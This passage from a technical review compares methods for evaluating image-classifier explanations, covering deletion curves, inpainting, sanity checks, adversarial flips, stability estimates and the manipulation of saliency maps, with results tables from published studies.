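| Surrogate agreement | Only methods with a surrogate, such as LIME | Only methods with a surrogate, such as ABELE |
| Flip rate | No, since a map contains no new image | Yes |
| Deletion and insertion curves | Yes | Only after conversion to a map |
| Recovery of a planted feature | Yes | Yes |
| Randomising the classifier | Yes | Yes, with some changes to the test |

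The usual summary of a deletion curve is the area under it. Suppose an X-ray has a pneumonia score of 0.9 and the user removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map, the score falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives an area of about 0.23. With another, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, which gives an area of about 0.52. The first map is better on this measure because its top-ranked pixels include more of what the score depended on. For an insertion curve, a larger area is better.

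### Surrogate agreement: ABELE and LIME

Guidotti and colleagues compared ABELE's surrogate, a decision tree on latent codes, with LIME's, a linear model on superpixels. On random forests, ABELE's surrogate agreed with the classifier more often than LIME's for all three image collections, but on neural networks LIME's was slightly ahead. For both kinds of classifier, ABELE's agreement varied much less from image to image. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that ABELE's surrogate is more faithful, but that conclusion is too strong given the neural network results.

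Agreement scores for LIME and ABELE are also harder to compare than they look, because their surrogates are tested on different kinds of altered images. LIME greys out parts of the photograph, while ABELE uses a generator. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found that a network often gave LIME's greyed photographs a near-zero probability for the original class, whichever part was covered. The network labelled about a fifth of them jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). A surrogate that always answered "some other class" would agree with the classifier on most such images without explaining its decisions. A constant answer would be right on only about half of ABELE's images, because ABELE builds half of its neighbourhood from each side of the decision. Papers that report surrogate agreement should therefore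 include the score of a constant answer.

Guidotti and colleagues also used ABELE's exemplars and counter-exemplars to classify new images by their nearest match. With one to four of each, ABELE's generated images worked better than real images chosen by two standard selection methods. With more than four, one of those methods did better than ABELE. This test uses the true labels, so it measures how typical the exemplars are of their class rather than their fidelity to the classifier.

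### Masking creates unfamiliar images

Deletion curves, occlusion and LIME all involve replacing part of an image. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that if the replacement is a grey patch, blur or noise, the explanation may describe how the classifier reacts to this unfamiliar filler.

In one photograph tested by Agarwal and Nguyen, the classifier's probability for "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car. It fell to 0.003 when grey superpixels instead covered much of the background and left the car visible. The larger drop does not necessarily mean that the background matters more than the car.

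The filler can also fail to remove the object. Agarwal and Nguyen outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced it in four ways and asked a network to classify the results:

| What replaced the bird | Share still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A bird's outline remains visible after both blurring and greying out, and apparently that is sometimes enough for the classifier to recognize the bird. Noise removed the most evidence but also looks the least natural, so a low score in this table is not a good enough reason by itself to choose a filler.

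The choice of fill colour can strongly affect the results of a masking test, as ABELE's evaluation shows. Guidotti and colleagues replaced all pixels whose value on a map fell below a chosen percentile, then counted how many images kept their label. On small colour photographs, ABELE's maps did best with every fill colour. On clothing and digits, they were among the best with grey or white, but with black they were average on clothing and did poorly on digits. A black fill erases the white strokes of a handwritten digit but barely changes its black background, while a white fill covers the background and barely changes the strokes.

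The test is also poorly suited to ABELE's map, where values near zero are supposed to mark the essential pixels. The test removes the pixels with the lowest values first. Taken literally, this deletes the pixels that appear only in the exemplars, then the essential ones, and keeps those that can supposedly vary. Good results on this test are therefore hard to interpret as support for the map.

### Filling the gap with a generative model

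Chang and colleagues replace removed pixels with content from an inpainter, a generative model that fills a hole in an image to match its surroundings. If $x_r$ is the removed region and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest, the quantity they want is the classifier's average output over plausible fillings:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

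Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5. It draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the holes with the inpainter and runs the classifier on the resulting images. It then adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent to find a small set of pixels that preserves the class score. The final probabilities are the saliency map. FIDO needs a differentiable classifier, although Chang and colleagues call it model-agnostic.

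One test of FIDO used 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Each was cropped to the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarged and given to the classifier again. The score is lower, and better, when a small box keeps a high class probability. FIDO scored −0.021 when it filled the removed regions with a strong inpainter and 0.836 when it filled them with the average colour. Grad-CAM scored 0.433 and the plain gradient 0.577.

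FIDO did badly at finding whole objects. Its boxes missed the boxes people had drawn in 57.0% of photographs, while a fixed box in the centre missed in 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that a classifier may need only a small part of an object, or something beside it. For example, the map for one fish highlighted the net around it. Their reply seems right, because a test against human boxes measures agreement with people, and a faithful map would fail it if the classifier relied on the net.

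Agarwal and Nguyen point out a weakness in FIDO's objective, which keeps the object and removes everything else. The inpainter then has to generate a whole background around the object, a task it was not trained for. In their tests on bird photographs, it added feathers and beaks to the background. They therefore look for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the class score, so that the inpainter has to fill in only the object.

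They added an inpainter to three existing methods and left two of them otherwise unchanged. The third, Meaningful Perturbation, learns which region to blur. They first simplified it, then replaced the blur with generated content. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Method | ImageNet, usual filler | ImageNet, inpainter | Places365, usual filler | Places365, inpainter |
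|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding patch | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.256 | 0.194 |
| LIME | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, simplified | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| FIDO | – | 0.164 | – | 0.199 |
| Random map | 0.208 | – | 0.215 | – |

The inpainter improved the maps in every comparison, even though the test set deleted pixels to grey and so scored the maps using unnatural images. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, ordinary occlusion did worse than a random map. LIME with an inpainter has the lowest value on both collections, although Agarwal and Nguyen write that their version of Meaningful Perturbation does. Chang and colleagues scored their maps with the same inpainter that had made them, and they admit that this may have favoured FIDO.

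Realistic filling sometimes helps only a little. When Agarwal and Nguyen measured how well Meaningful Perturbation located objects, simplifying the method cut the error from 29.35% to 24.4%, and adding the inpainter cut it only slightly further, to 24.03%.

An inpainter also changes what the map measures. When it filled a hole in the freight car by completing the car, the class probability fell less than with a grey patch. If the user removed a patch of haze from the middle of a hazy lung, a good inpainter would probably draw more haze, and the map would show the patch as unimportant. That result is correct if the user wants to know what the patch adds to its surroundings, but misleading if they want to know whether the classifier reacts to haze.

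### Randomising the network's weights

A gradient map may reflect the image more than the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and comparing each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the training examples. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it can't be showing what the network has learned about the classes.

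Randomising the classifier's weights clearly changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, so both passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same when the upper layers were randomised. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results, since their maps still resembled the image after randomisation. Both multiply a gradient by pixel values or by differences from a baseline, which do not change with the weights. Chang and colleagues describe the general finding as a bias that comes from the convolutional architecture and does not depend on the weights.

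Sundararajan and Taly replied in the same year that the result for Integrated Gradients came from two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had ignored the signs of the values, and they had included pixels that the choice of baseline forces to zero. Once Sundararajan and Taly corrected for both, the maps of the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. This supports the method's numerical values more than its images, because a doctor who sees a map of absolute values will still see the outline of the ribs.

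Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks confounded the test. If each image contains one bright object on an empty background, any map has little else to highlight, even when the network is random. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. Maps that are close to pure noise score very well, because noise never resembles an earlier map. Also, randomising only the upper layers leaves strong activations in the lower ones. These activations probably still affect the output, so even a perfect map should change only partly.

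The test is therefore most useful for flagging methods that fail it. Guided backpropagation's failure is serious because its maps also depend little on the class. Passing is weak evidence of fidelity, and how much a map changes can't be used to rank the methods that pass.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

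- The method is complete: its values add up to the change in the output from the baseline.
- The method is linear. Roughly, if a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model can behave in almost any way near the input while its output at the input and far away stays the same. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

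Suppose that someone uses the attributions to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the values can guarantee better results than guessing:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Here, sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct "yes" answers, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct "no" answers. If someone ignored the attributions and tossed a coin, the two rates would add up to exactly 1.

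For example, suppose $x_1$ measures the haze in one part of a lung and contributes to the pneumonia score separately from everything else. Its contribution is $x_1$ in classifier A and $3x_1 - 2x_1^2$ in classifier B. Both contributions are 0 when $x_1 = 0$ and 1 when $x_1 = 1$. For an X-ray with $x_1 = 1$ and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the haze a value of 1 in both classifiers. But if the haze increases to 1.1, A's contribution rises to 1.10 and B's falls to 0.88. The attribution here depends only on the two ends of the path, so it is the same whether more haze would raise the score or lower it.

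The user can answer the question by querying each classifier once more with slightly more haze. Bilodeau and colleagues make the more general point that once the user has said exactly what they want to know, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than a complicated attribution method. The number of queries needed depends on how large a region the user cares about and how quickly the output can vary within it.

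The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that Integrated Gradients usually misleads on trained networks. It also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. In the example, the gradient would correctly give +1 for A and −1 for B, but it would not show the effect of larger changes. A latent search is closer to the repeated evaluation that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, provided the user runs the classifier on the finished image. The result is then the classifier's actual output for that image, and it requires no assumption about the images in between.

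### Running a randomisation test on a latent search

The idea behind the test of Adebayo and colleagues also applies to a latent search. If the search removes haze from an X-ray even when the classifier's weights are random, the change comes from the generator.

1. Run the search on about 100 images with the real classifier, then run it again with a different random seed. Subtract each reconstruction from its final image and save the differences.
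2. Make a stand-in for the classifier. With white-box access, copy the network and randomise its weights. With black-box access, train another classifier on similar images with shuffled labels.
3. Run the same search on the stand-in. Keep the generator, the starting codes and the weight on distance as they were.
4. Correlate the saved differences from the two real runs, then correlate those of a real run with those of the stand-in.

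Suppose the differences correlate at 0.80 between the two real runs. A correlation of 0.15 with the stand-in would show that the changes depend heavily on the classifier, while a correlation of 0.75 would show that they depend little on it.

A random network may give nearly the same score to every image, so a target of 0.5 could be impossible to reach. Setting the target by rank is safer. If the real classifier's target is lower than 90% of its scores for other X-rays, the random network's target should be lower than 90% of its own scores. A failed search on the random network shows little, since the cause may be that its scores barely vary.

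The user must also repeat every earlier step that used the real classifier. For TIME and *LeapFactual*, the user relabels the images with the stand-in and trains again. For StylEx or medXGAN, the user retrains the generator, which would otherwise retain what it learned from the real classifier.

### Flips that another network does not share

A search can find an image that flips the classifier's label only because of a quirk in its exact weights. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) check for this in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* by training a new network to imitate the classifier from different starting weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactual images that also flip the copy's label. This test reverses the logic of weight randomisation, because the copy behaves roughly like the original but has different weights,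 so a good explanation should still hold.

Their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), also begins by training a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients. It follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model and stops when the real classifier's output crosses the target. The table compares SCE with three other diffusion methods that use gradients. The first figure in each cell is the flip rate. The second is the share of all attempts that flipped both networks, calculated by multiplying the two published rates.

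| Method | Smiling | Smiling, with a planted tag | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0%, 97.0% | 34.0%, 19.0% | 56.5%, 16.5% |
| DiME | 100%, 91.0% | 88.5%, 11.0% | 93.0%, 41.5% |
| FastDiME | 100%, 78.0% | 57.5%, 8.5% | 77.5%, 46.5% |
| SCE | 81.0%, 75.0% | 94.0%, 94.0% | 53.0%, 53.0% |

DiME's flip rate on faces with a planted tag is 88.5%, but it falls to 11% when checked against the copy of the classifier. SCE did far better on these faces, but it had the lowest combined share on ordinary smiles and only a modest lead on tissue slides. The test probably favours SCE somewhat, because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and is therefore likely to do well on another.

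A user looking for security weaknesses should also keep the flips that fail on the copy. Failure on the copy shows that the pattern behind a flip is specific to the original classifier's weights and probably has little to do with what that classifier learned about the disease. But if a hospital uses the original classifier, a faint pattern that changes its label is still a real and worrying flaw.

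Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, use a less demanding check that only requires querying the classifier. They blur each counterfactual image slightly, which should destroy faint adversarial patterns, and see whether the classifier still gives it the target label. On handwritten digits, the share with the target label fell from 100% to 61% for one GAN method, 79% for another, and 99% for their own method.

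The blur test misses many adversarial images. After blurring, 99% of the blood-cell images altered by PGD, a standard adversarial attack, kept their target label. Chowdhury and colleagues also judge by eye that some of their own first flipped images of clothing and blood cells are adversarial, yet 99% of those images pass. Blurring can also change labels by itself. For one older method, the share of blood-cell images with the target label rose from 14% to 44% after blurring. Blurring some unaltered images would show how much of any change comes from the blur.

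### Recovering a planted feature

Of these measures, only a planted feature tests both families of methods against the same known answer. Bender and colleagues added a small copyright tag to the corner of celebrity portraits so that the tag correlated with smiling. A saliency map passes if it highlights that corner, and a counterfactual image passes if it adds or removes the tag. Before scoring either, the researcher should paste the tag into images without it and confirm that the classifier's score changes, because a network doesn't necessarily learn every shortcut in its training data.

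Bender and colleagues planted a different kind of shortcut in drawings of a square on a plain background. The network should have used the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background was correlated with it in the training data, and the network learned to use the background. They then compared how often counterfactual images changed the dominant feature with how often that feature actually dominated. A value of 100% means the two rates match.

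SCE scored 103.9%, slightly too high. DiME scored 0%, FastDiME 7.4% and ACE 36.7%, though ACE's score is based on very few images because it flipped the label on only 3.4% of them. Searches without SCE's smoothing can thus flip the label by changing the minor feature and never reveal the one the classifier mainly uses. When Bender and colleagues removed the smoothing from SCE, its flip rate on these drawings fell from 100% to 2%.

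The choice of planted feature can favour one family of methods. A saliency map can point exactly to a tag that has a fixed place. Background brightness covers most of the drawing, so a map that highlighted all of it would not show whether brightness, texture or shape was responsible. A fair comparison needs at least one localised feature and one that is spread across the image.

Bender and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help repair a classifier. A simulated user who knows the right answers looks at the counterfactual images and proposes additions to the training data. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that disappears after retraining, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%. For the network that had learned the copyright tag, the gain was 69.6% with SCE, 37.8% with ACE and 3.0% with DiME. In this case, the methods rank in the same order as they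 do by non-adversarial rate, which suggests that flips that fail on the copy also do little to help repair the classifier.

### Two errors that come from the generator

If the generator can't draw a feature that the classifier uses, a latent search can leave that feature out of the explanation. The search may still flip the label by changing other features. Neither the flip rate nor a realism test will reveal the omission, because the label does flip and the image looks realistic. Classifying the generator's reconstruction of the original image may reveal it, and so may a gradient map.

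The generator can also add correlated changes that the classifier ignores, such as a smaller heart alongside clearer lungs. The flip rate doesn't reveal this error either, but undoing the changes one at a time does.

Searching for a second explanation helps with both errors. After SCE finds one counterfactual image, it blocks the same changes and searches again. For a classifier of blond hair, it found that darkening the hair changed the label, and so did altering features associated with a person's sex. If a single image had changed both, it would be unclear whether the classifier used sex or the generator had merely added that change. Because the second search had to avoid the first one's changes, its success is better evidence that the classifier uses both.

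These errors also affect saliency maps that rely on an inpainter. The inpainter added feathers to the background of the bird photographs, and when it completed the freight car, it restored a feature the user meant to remove.

### Whose boundary does the image show?

Chowdhury and colleagues make a more basic objection to latent search. Most methods encode the image with one outside network and draw the result with another, so in their view the path from the original to the counterfactual does not reflect the classifier's own decision boundary. Their alternative, Mirror-CFE, works with the features in the classifier's last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat and has a known position. If $z_s$ holds the features of the original image, $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights and $b$ is the difference between their constant terms, the method moves along

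$$z_k = z_s - 2k\,\frac{w^{T} z_s + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

At $k = 0.5$ the point lies on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ it is the original point's mirror image across the boundary. For example, if $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $z_s = (-1, -0.5)$, the score difference is −5. It is 0 at the boundary point $(-0.4, 0.3)$ and +5 at the mirror image $(0.2, 1.1)$. The published formula divides by the length of $w$ only once, so $k = 0.5$ gives a point on the boundary only if that length is 1.

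Mirror-CFE finds the nearest boundary point exactly, but only as a list of features, so Chowdhury and colleagues train a generator to turn those features into an image. For larger images, they also give the generator details from the classifier's earlier layers, because the last layer has lost them. When they trained the generator in the usual way to stay close to the original image, it learned to add invisible adversarial noise, so they added another penalty to prevent this. They measure how closely the finished image matches the planned features and scores, but only for Mirror-CFE, because the other methods don't produce planned features to compare with. The measure therefore can't show that Mirror-CFE is more faithful than the other methods.

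Their objection to outside generators also seems too strong. If a search runs its final image through the classifier and the label changes, the image has crossed the classifier's decision boundary, regardless of who trained the generator. But the label change doesn't show whether the image crossed at the nearest point or whether all the visible changes were necessary.

*LeapFactual* departs from the classifier's boundary on purpose. Its optional second phase pushes an image further towards the target class after the label has flipped, and it calls the results reliable. It tested their value on a collection of about 18,000 galaxy photographs in ten classes. A weak classifier, trained on a fifth of the training images, reached an accuracy of 0.811. For each of these images, the method generated counterfactuals for the other nine classes, labelled them with their target class and added some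 or all of them to the training data:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the real images | 0.811 |
| The same, with all ordinary counterfactuals | 0.797 |
| The same, with 10% of the reliable ones | 0.816 |
| The same, with all reliable ones | 0.824 |
| All the real images | 0.853 |

The reliable images closed about 31% of the gap between the weak classifier and one trained on all the data. A stronger classifier, trained on all the real images, agreed with the target label for only 47% of the ordinary counterfactuals, but for 82% after 25 steps of the second phase. The images also became less similar to the originals, with the similarity score falling from 0.86 to 0.74.

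Supporters of the extra push can argue that images near the boundary are a poor guide to what a classifier has learned, because an image that has barely crossed it may depend on small irregularities. Bender and colleagues smooth the classifier first for the same reason. The flow that pushes the images was trained on the classifier's own labels, and the weak classifier still gave the target label to 96% of the pushed images. These images arguably show more clearly what the classifier associates with a round or a cigar-shaped galaxy.

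The argument against this is that the extra changes were unnecessary for the decision. *LeapFactual* also chose the second phase's settings by how often the strong classifier agreed with the result. The final images therefore depend partly on a network trained on five times as much data, and a user with only the weak classifier could not have tuned the settings this way. If the weak classifier had relied on a shortcut, the push could add genuine features of the class to the image and hide that the shortcut alone had been enough.

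The accuracy results don't show whether the explanations match what the classifier uses, because they measure how well the images work as training data. The ordinary counterfactuals probably did harm in training because their labels were wrong, as the strong classifier disagreed with more than half of them. Such images are still good explanations because they expose the weak classifier's mistakes. In Bender and colleagues' repair test, where the simulated user knew the right answers, counterfactual images made for the flawed classifier could improve it.

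On balance, the first image that flips the label explains the classifier better, provided it passes a check for adversarial patterns. The image pushed further past that point is better described as a picture of the target class. Showing both images with their classifier scores lets a reader see which changes were enough to flip the label and which came only afterwards.

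## Checking stability: does the explanation survive small changes and repeated runs?

A doctor who runs an explanation method twice on the same X-ray will expect the same result, and nearly the same result for a second X-ray taken a minute later. Adding faint noise to an image tests whether the explanation changes when nothing important in the image has changed. Comparing the image's explanation with that of a similar real image with the same label tests whether similar patients get similar explanations. Rerunning the method on the unchanged image with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, tests how much of the explanation is due to chance.

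Repeated runs on the unchanged image should come before tests with small changes. Most gradient maps are the same on every run, but SmoothGrad, LIME, RISE and many latent searches use random numbers, so their results can vary. If two LIME maps of the same X-ray differ, a difference that appears after adding noise to the X-ray may not be caused by the noise.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

The usual measure for the first two tests comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They divide the change in the map by the change in the image, and take the largest ratio they can find near the image:

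$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert}{\lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

Here $E(x)$ is the map for image $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum distance to the other image. If noise moves an X-ray by 0.6 and its map by 0.3, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If another noisy copy is only 0.1 away and its map differs by 0.2, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. The estimate for this X-ray is the larger ratio, 2, even though the map changed less for the second copy.

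Nobody can try every image within the limit, so the published values are lower bounds. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per search for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Even with fewer evaluations, LIME did noticeably badly on handwritten digits. For similar real images, they took the maximum over the test images within the limit, which required no search.

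In one example, a network recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. The search found a copy of the image that looks almost the same to a person and has a probability of 0.7307, but its plain gradient map is very different.

The maps need a common scale before anyone compares their ratios, because multiplying a map by ten also multiplies its ratio by ten. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows one RISE map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550. The second range is 25 times as wide, so the same rearrangement of bright and dark areas would count as a change 25 times as large. Dividing each map by the sum of its absolute values removes this difference. The image distances also need a common scale, since pixel values may run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

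A method that returned the same grey rectangle for every image would score 0, the best possible value, but explain nothing. A constant map can be correct for a linear classifier, though, because the classifier's weights, and therefore its gradient map, are the same for every image. Both cases score 0, so a stability test needs a fidelity test too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and they use the estimate only to compare methods.

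### ABELE's results

Guidotti and colleagues used this estimate to compare ABELE's difference maps with six other kinds of map. For the noise test, they turned random pixels black or white (salt-and-pepper noise). The table gives the mean and standard deviation (lower is better) for neural networks trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST).

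| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABELE | 0.575 ± 0.10 | 0.455 ± 0.06 | 0.380 ± 0.04 |
| Plain gradient | 0.468 ± 0.05 | 0.415 ± 0.03 | 0.393 ± 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.518 ± 0.08 | 0.490 ± 0.09 | 0.729 ± 0.21 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.518 ± 0.08 | 0.490 ± 0.09 | 0.729 ± 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.561 ± 0.10 | 0.554 ± 0.18 | 0.776 ± 0.22 |
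| Occlusion | 0.957 ± 0.14 | 0.908 ± 0.23 | 0.726 ± 0.21 |
| LIME | 1.898 ± 0.29 | 1.616 ± 0.17 | 1.485 ± 0.14 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. The variant tested here is nearly equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks, which is why their rows are identical.

Guidotti and colleagues claim in their abstract that ABELE is more stable than existing explainers, but the plain gradient did better on two of the three datasets. ABELE's lead on the third, 0.013, is small compared with the variation between images. In their discussion, they claim only that ABELE is comparable to gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which they name as the best performers. The plain gradient was more stable than both on every dataset.

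The coherence test, which uses similar real images, gave almost the same results as the test with noisy copies. In the same order of datasets, ABELE scored 0.575, 0.451 and 0.380, the plain gradient 0.471, 0.413 and 0.391, and LIME 1.919, 1.618 and 1.475. The agreement is surprising because a noisy copy of a boot is a very different kind of neighbour from a picture of another boot.

ABELE's advantage over LIME is much clearer, and it matters most to someone with only black-box access. On random forests, where gradient maps can't be used, ABELE scored 0.520, 0.453 and 0.371 in the noise test, while LIME scored about 1.46 each time. With similar images, ABELE scored 0.794, 0.821 and 0.568, and LIME scored 1.692, 2.534 and 2.593. Unless the testers fixed the seed, part of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling rather than the noise.

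ABELE's own scores are also hard to explain. Its map is the original image minus the median exemplar. If noise alters the original and the exemplars stay the same, the map changes by as much as the image and the ratio is 1. For a ratio of 0.38, the exemplars would have to reproduce most of the noise, which a decoder working from four numbers can't do. Guidotti and colleagues probably rescaled the maps, although they don't mention it. Rescaling the differences from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1 would give a ratio of 0.5, close to the reported values.

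The limit of 0.1 on the distance between images is also unclear. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white moves an image by 1, so most of the noisy copies would be too far away to count. Because details are missing, ABELE's scores are weak evidence that its exemplars stay stable under noise.

### Changing a gradient map without changing the label

Random noise is enough to move the brightest points of a gradient map. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels and compared the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after. On average, fewer than 30% of those pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

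This is a strict measure because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of such an image. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. A doctor looking for the highlighted lobe might notice little difference, but one looking for the exact brightest spot could be misled.

Small changes to an image disrupt saliency maps more when they are chosen deliberately. Ghorbani and colleagues altered a photograph of a trailer truck so that the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it could still be manipulated.

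Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. They adjusted the image $x'$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert E(x') - E_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets how strictly that output must stay the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. No label changed, and the output typically moved by about a thousandth. The attack takes a few thousand steps and needs the network's gradients, so an outsider with only black-box access could not run it in this form.

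A developer can also manipulate a saliency map by retraining the classifier, without changing the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that retraining can change these maps almost at will. Real images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel arrays, so a developer can choose the classifier's slopes in directions that lead off that surface without affecting its output on real images.

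### Why curvature allows it

A gradient map shows how steep the score is, and steepness can change quickly even where the score hardly moves. Suppose that a classifier's score depends on two pixels:

$$S = x_1 + 50\,x_2^2$$

At (0.7, 0) the score is 0.70 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map highlights only the first pixel. Brightening the second pixel by 0.02 raises the score to just 0.72, but it changes the gradient to (1, 2), which makes the second pixel brighter than the first on the map.

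Ghorbani and colleagues describe the general case with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. Images have so many pixels that tiny changes to them, each in the right direction, can add up to a large change in the gradient.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so moving along a sharply curved surface quickly changes the gradient's direction without changing the score. They prove that the direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. ReLUs create kinks in the surface, where the curvature is unbounded.

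An unstable map can still be accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly describes the network at both images, and that the network itself reacts very differently at two nearly identical points. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that the amount of stability to demand should depend on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a classifier may want to see every erratic response, including responses to background noise, whereas someone trying to learn about the disease needs the features that the classifier uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the classifier itself.

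### Smoothing the map or retraining the classifier

SmoothGrad's averaging of gradients over noisy copies reduces the effect of curvature. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, from 2021, proves that its Lipschitz constant, the upper limit on the ratio for any pair of images, is

$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Doubling the noise halves the limit, whatever the number of pixels. But with enough noise, the map approaches the constant map that scores perfectly and explains nothing.

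Dombrowski and colleagues propose a fix that takes less computation. They replace every ReLU with a softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner, but only while computing the map. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. On manipulated images, both methods recovered a map close to the original. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but maps from both methods were much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones.

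Another approach is to train a steadier classifier. Adversarial training slightly changes each training image in the way that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to label the changed image correctly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training that also blurs the network's early feature maps. Adversarial training made gradient maps sparser and steadier under image noise, and adding the blur made them steadier still.

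They also measured how much the map changes relative to the network's raw scores, and by this measure adversarial training made the maps less stable. The table shows this measure for plain gradient maps, the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, and the ratings from a study with 65 people. ImageNette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
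|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Map change relative to scores, Fashion-MNIST (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| The same, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| The same, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| "Sufficient information", rated 1 to 5 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
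| "I trust the classification", rated 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as the clearest map | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The blur restores some of the lost stability, but the maps remain slightly less stable on this measure than after ordinary training. The results for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. The blurred network scores 4.36 in the main results, worse than the 4.25 for ordinary training, but 4.16 in a later comparison of filters, which would be better.

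Adversarial training makes saliency maps steadier but the classifier much less accurate. On ImageNette, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 33.4%. The training also produces a different classifier, so the steadier maps can't explain one already in use.

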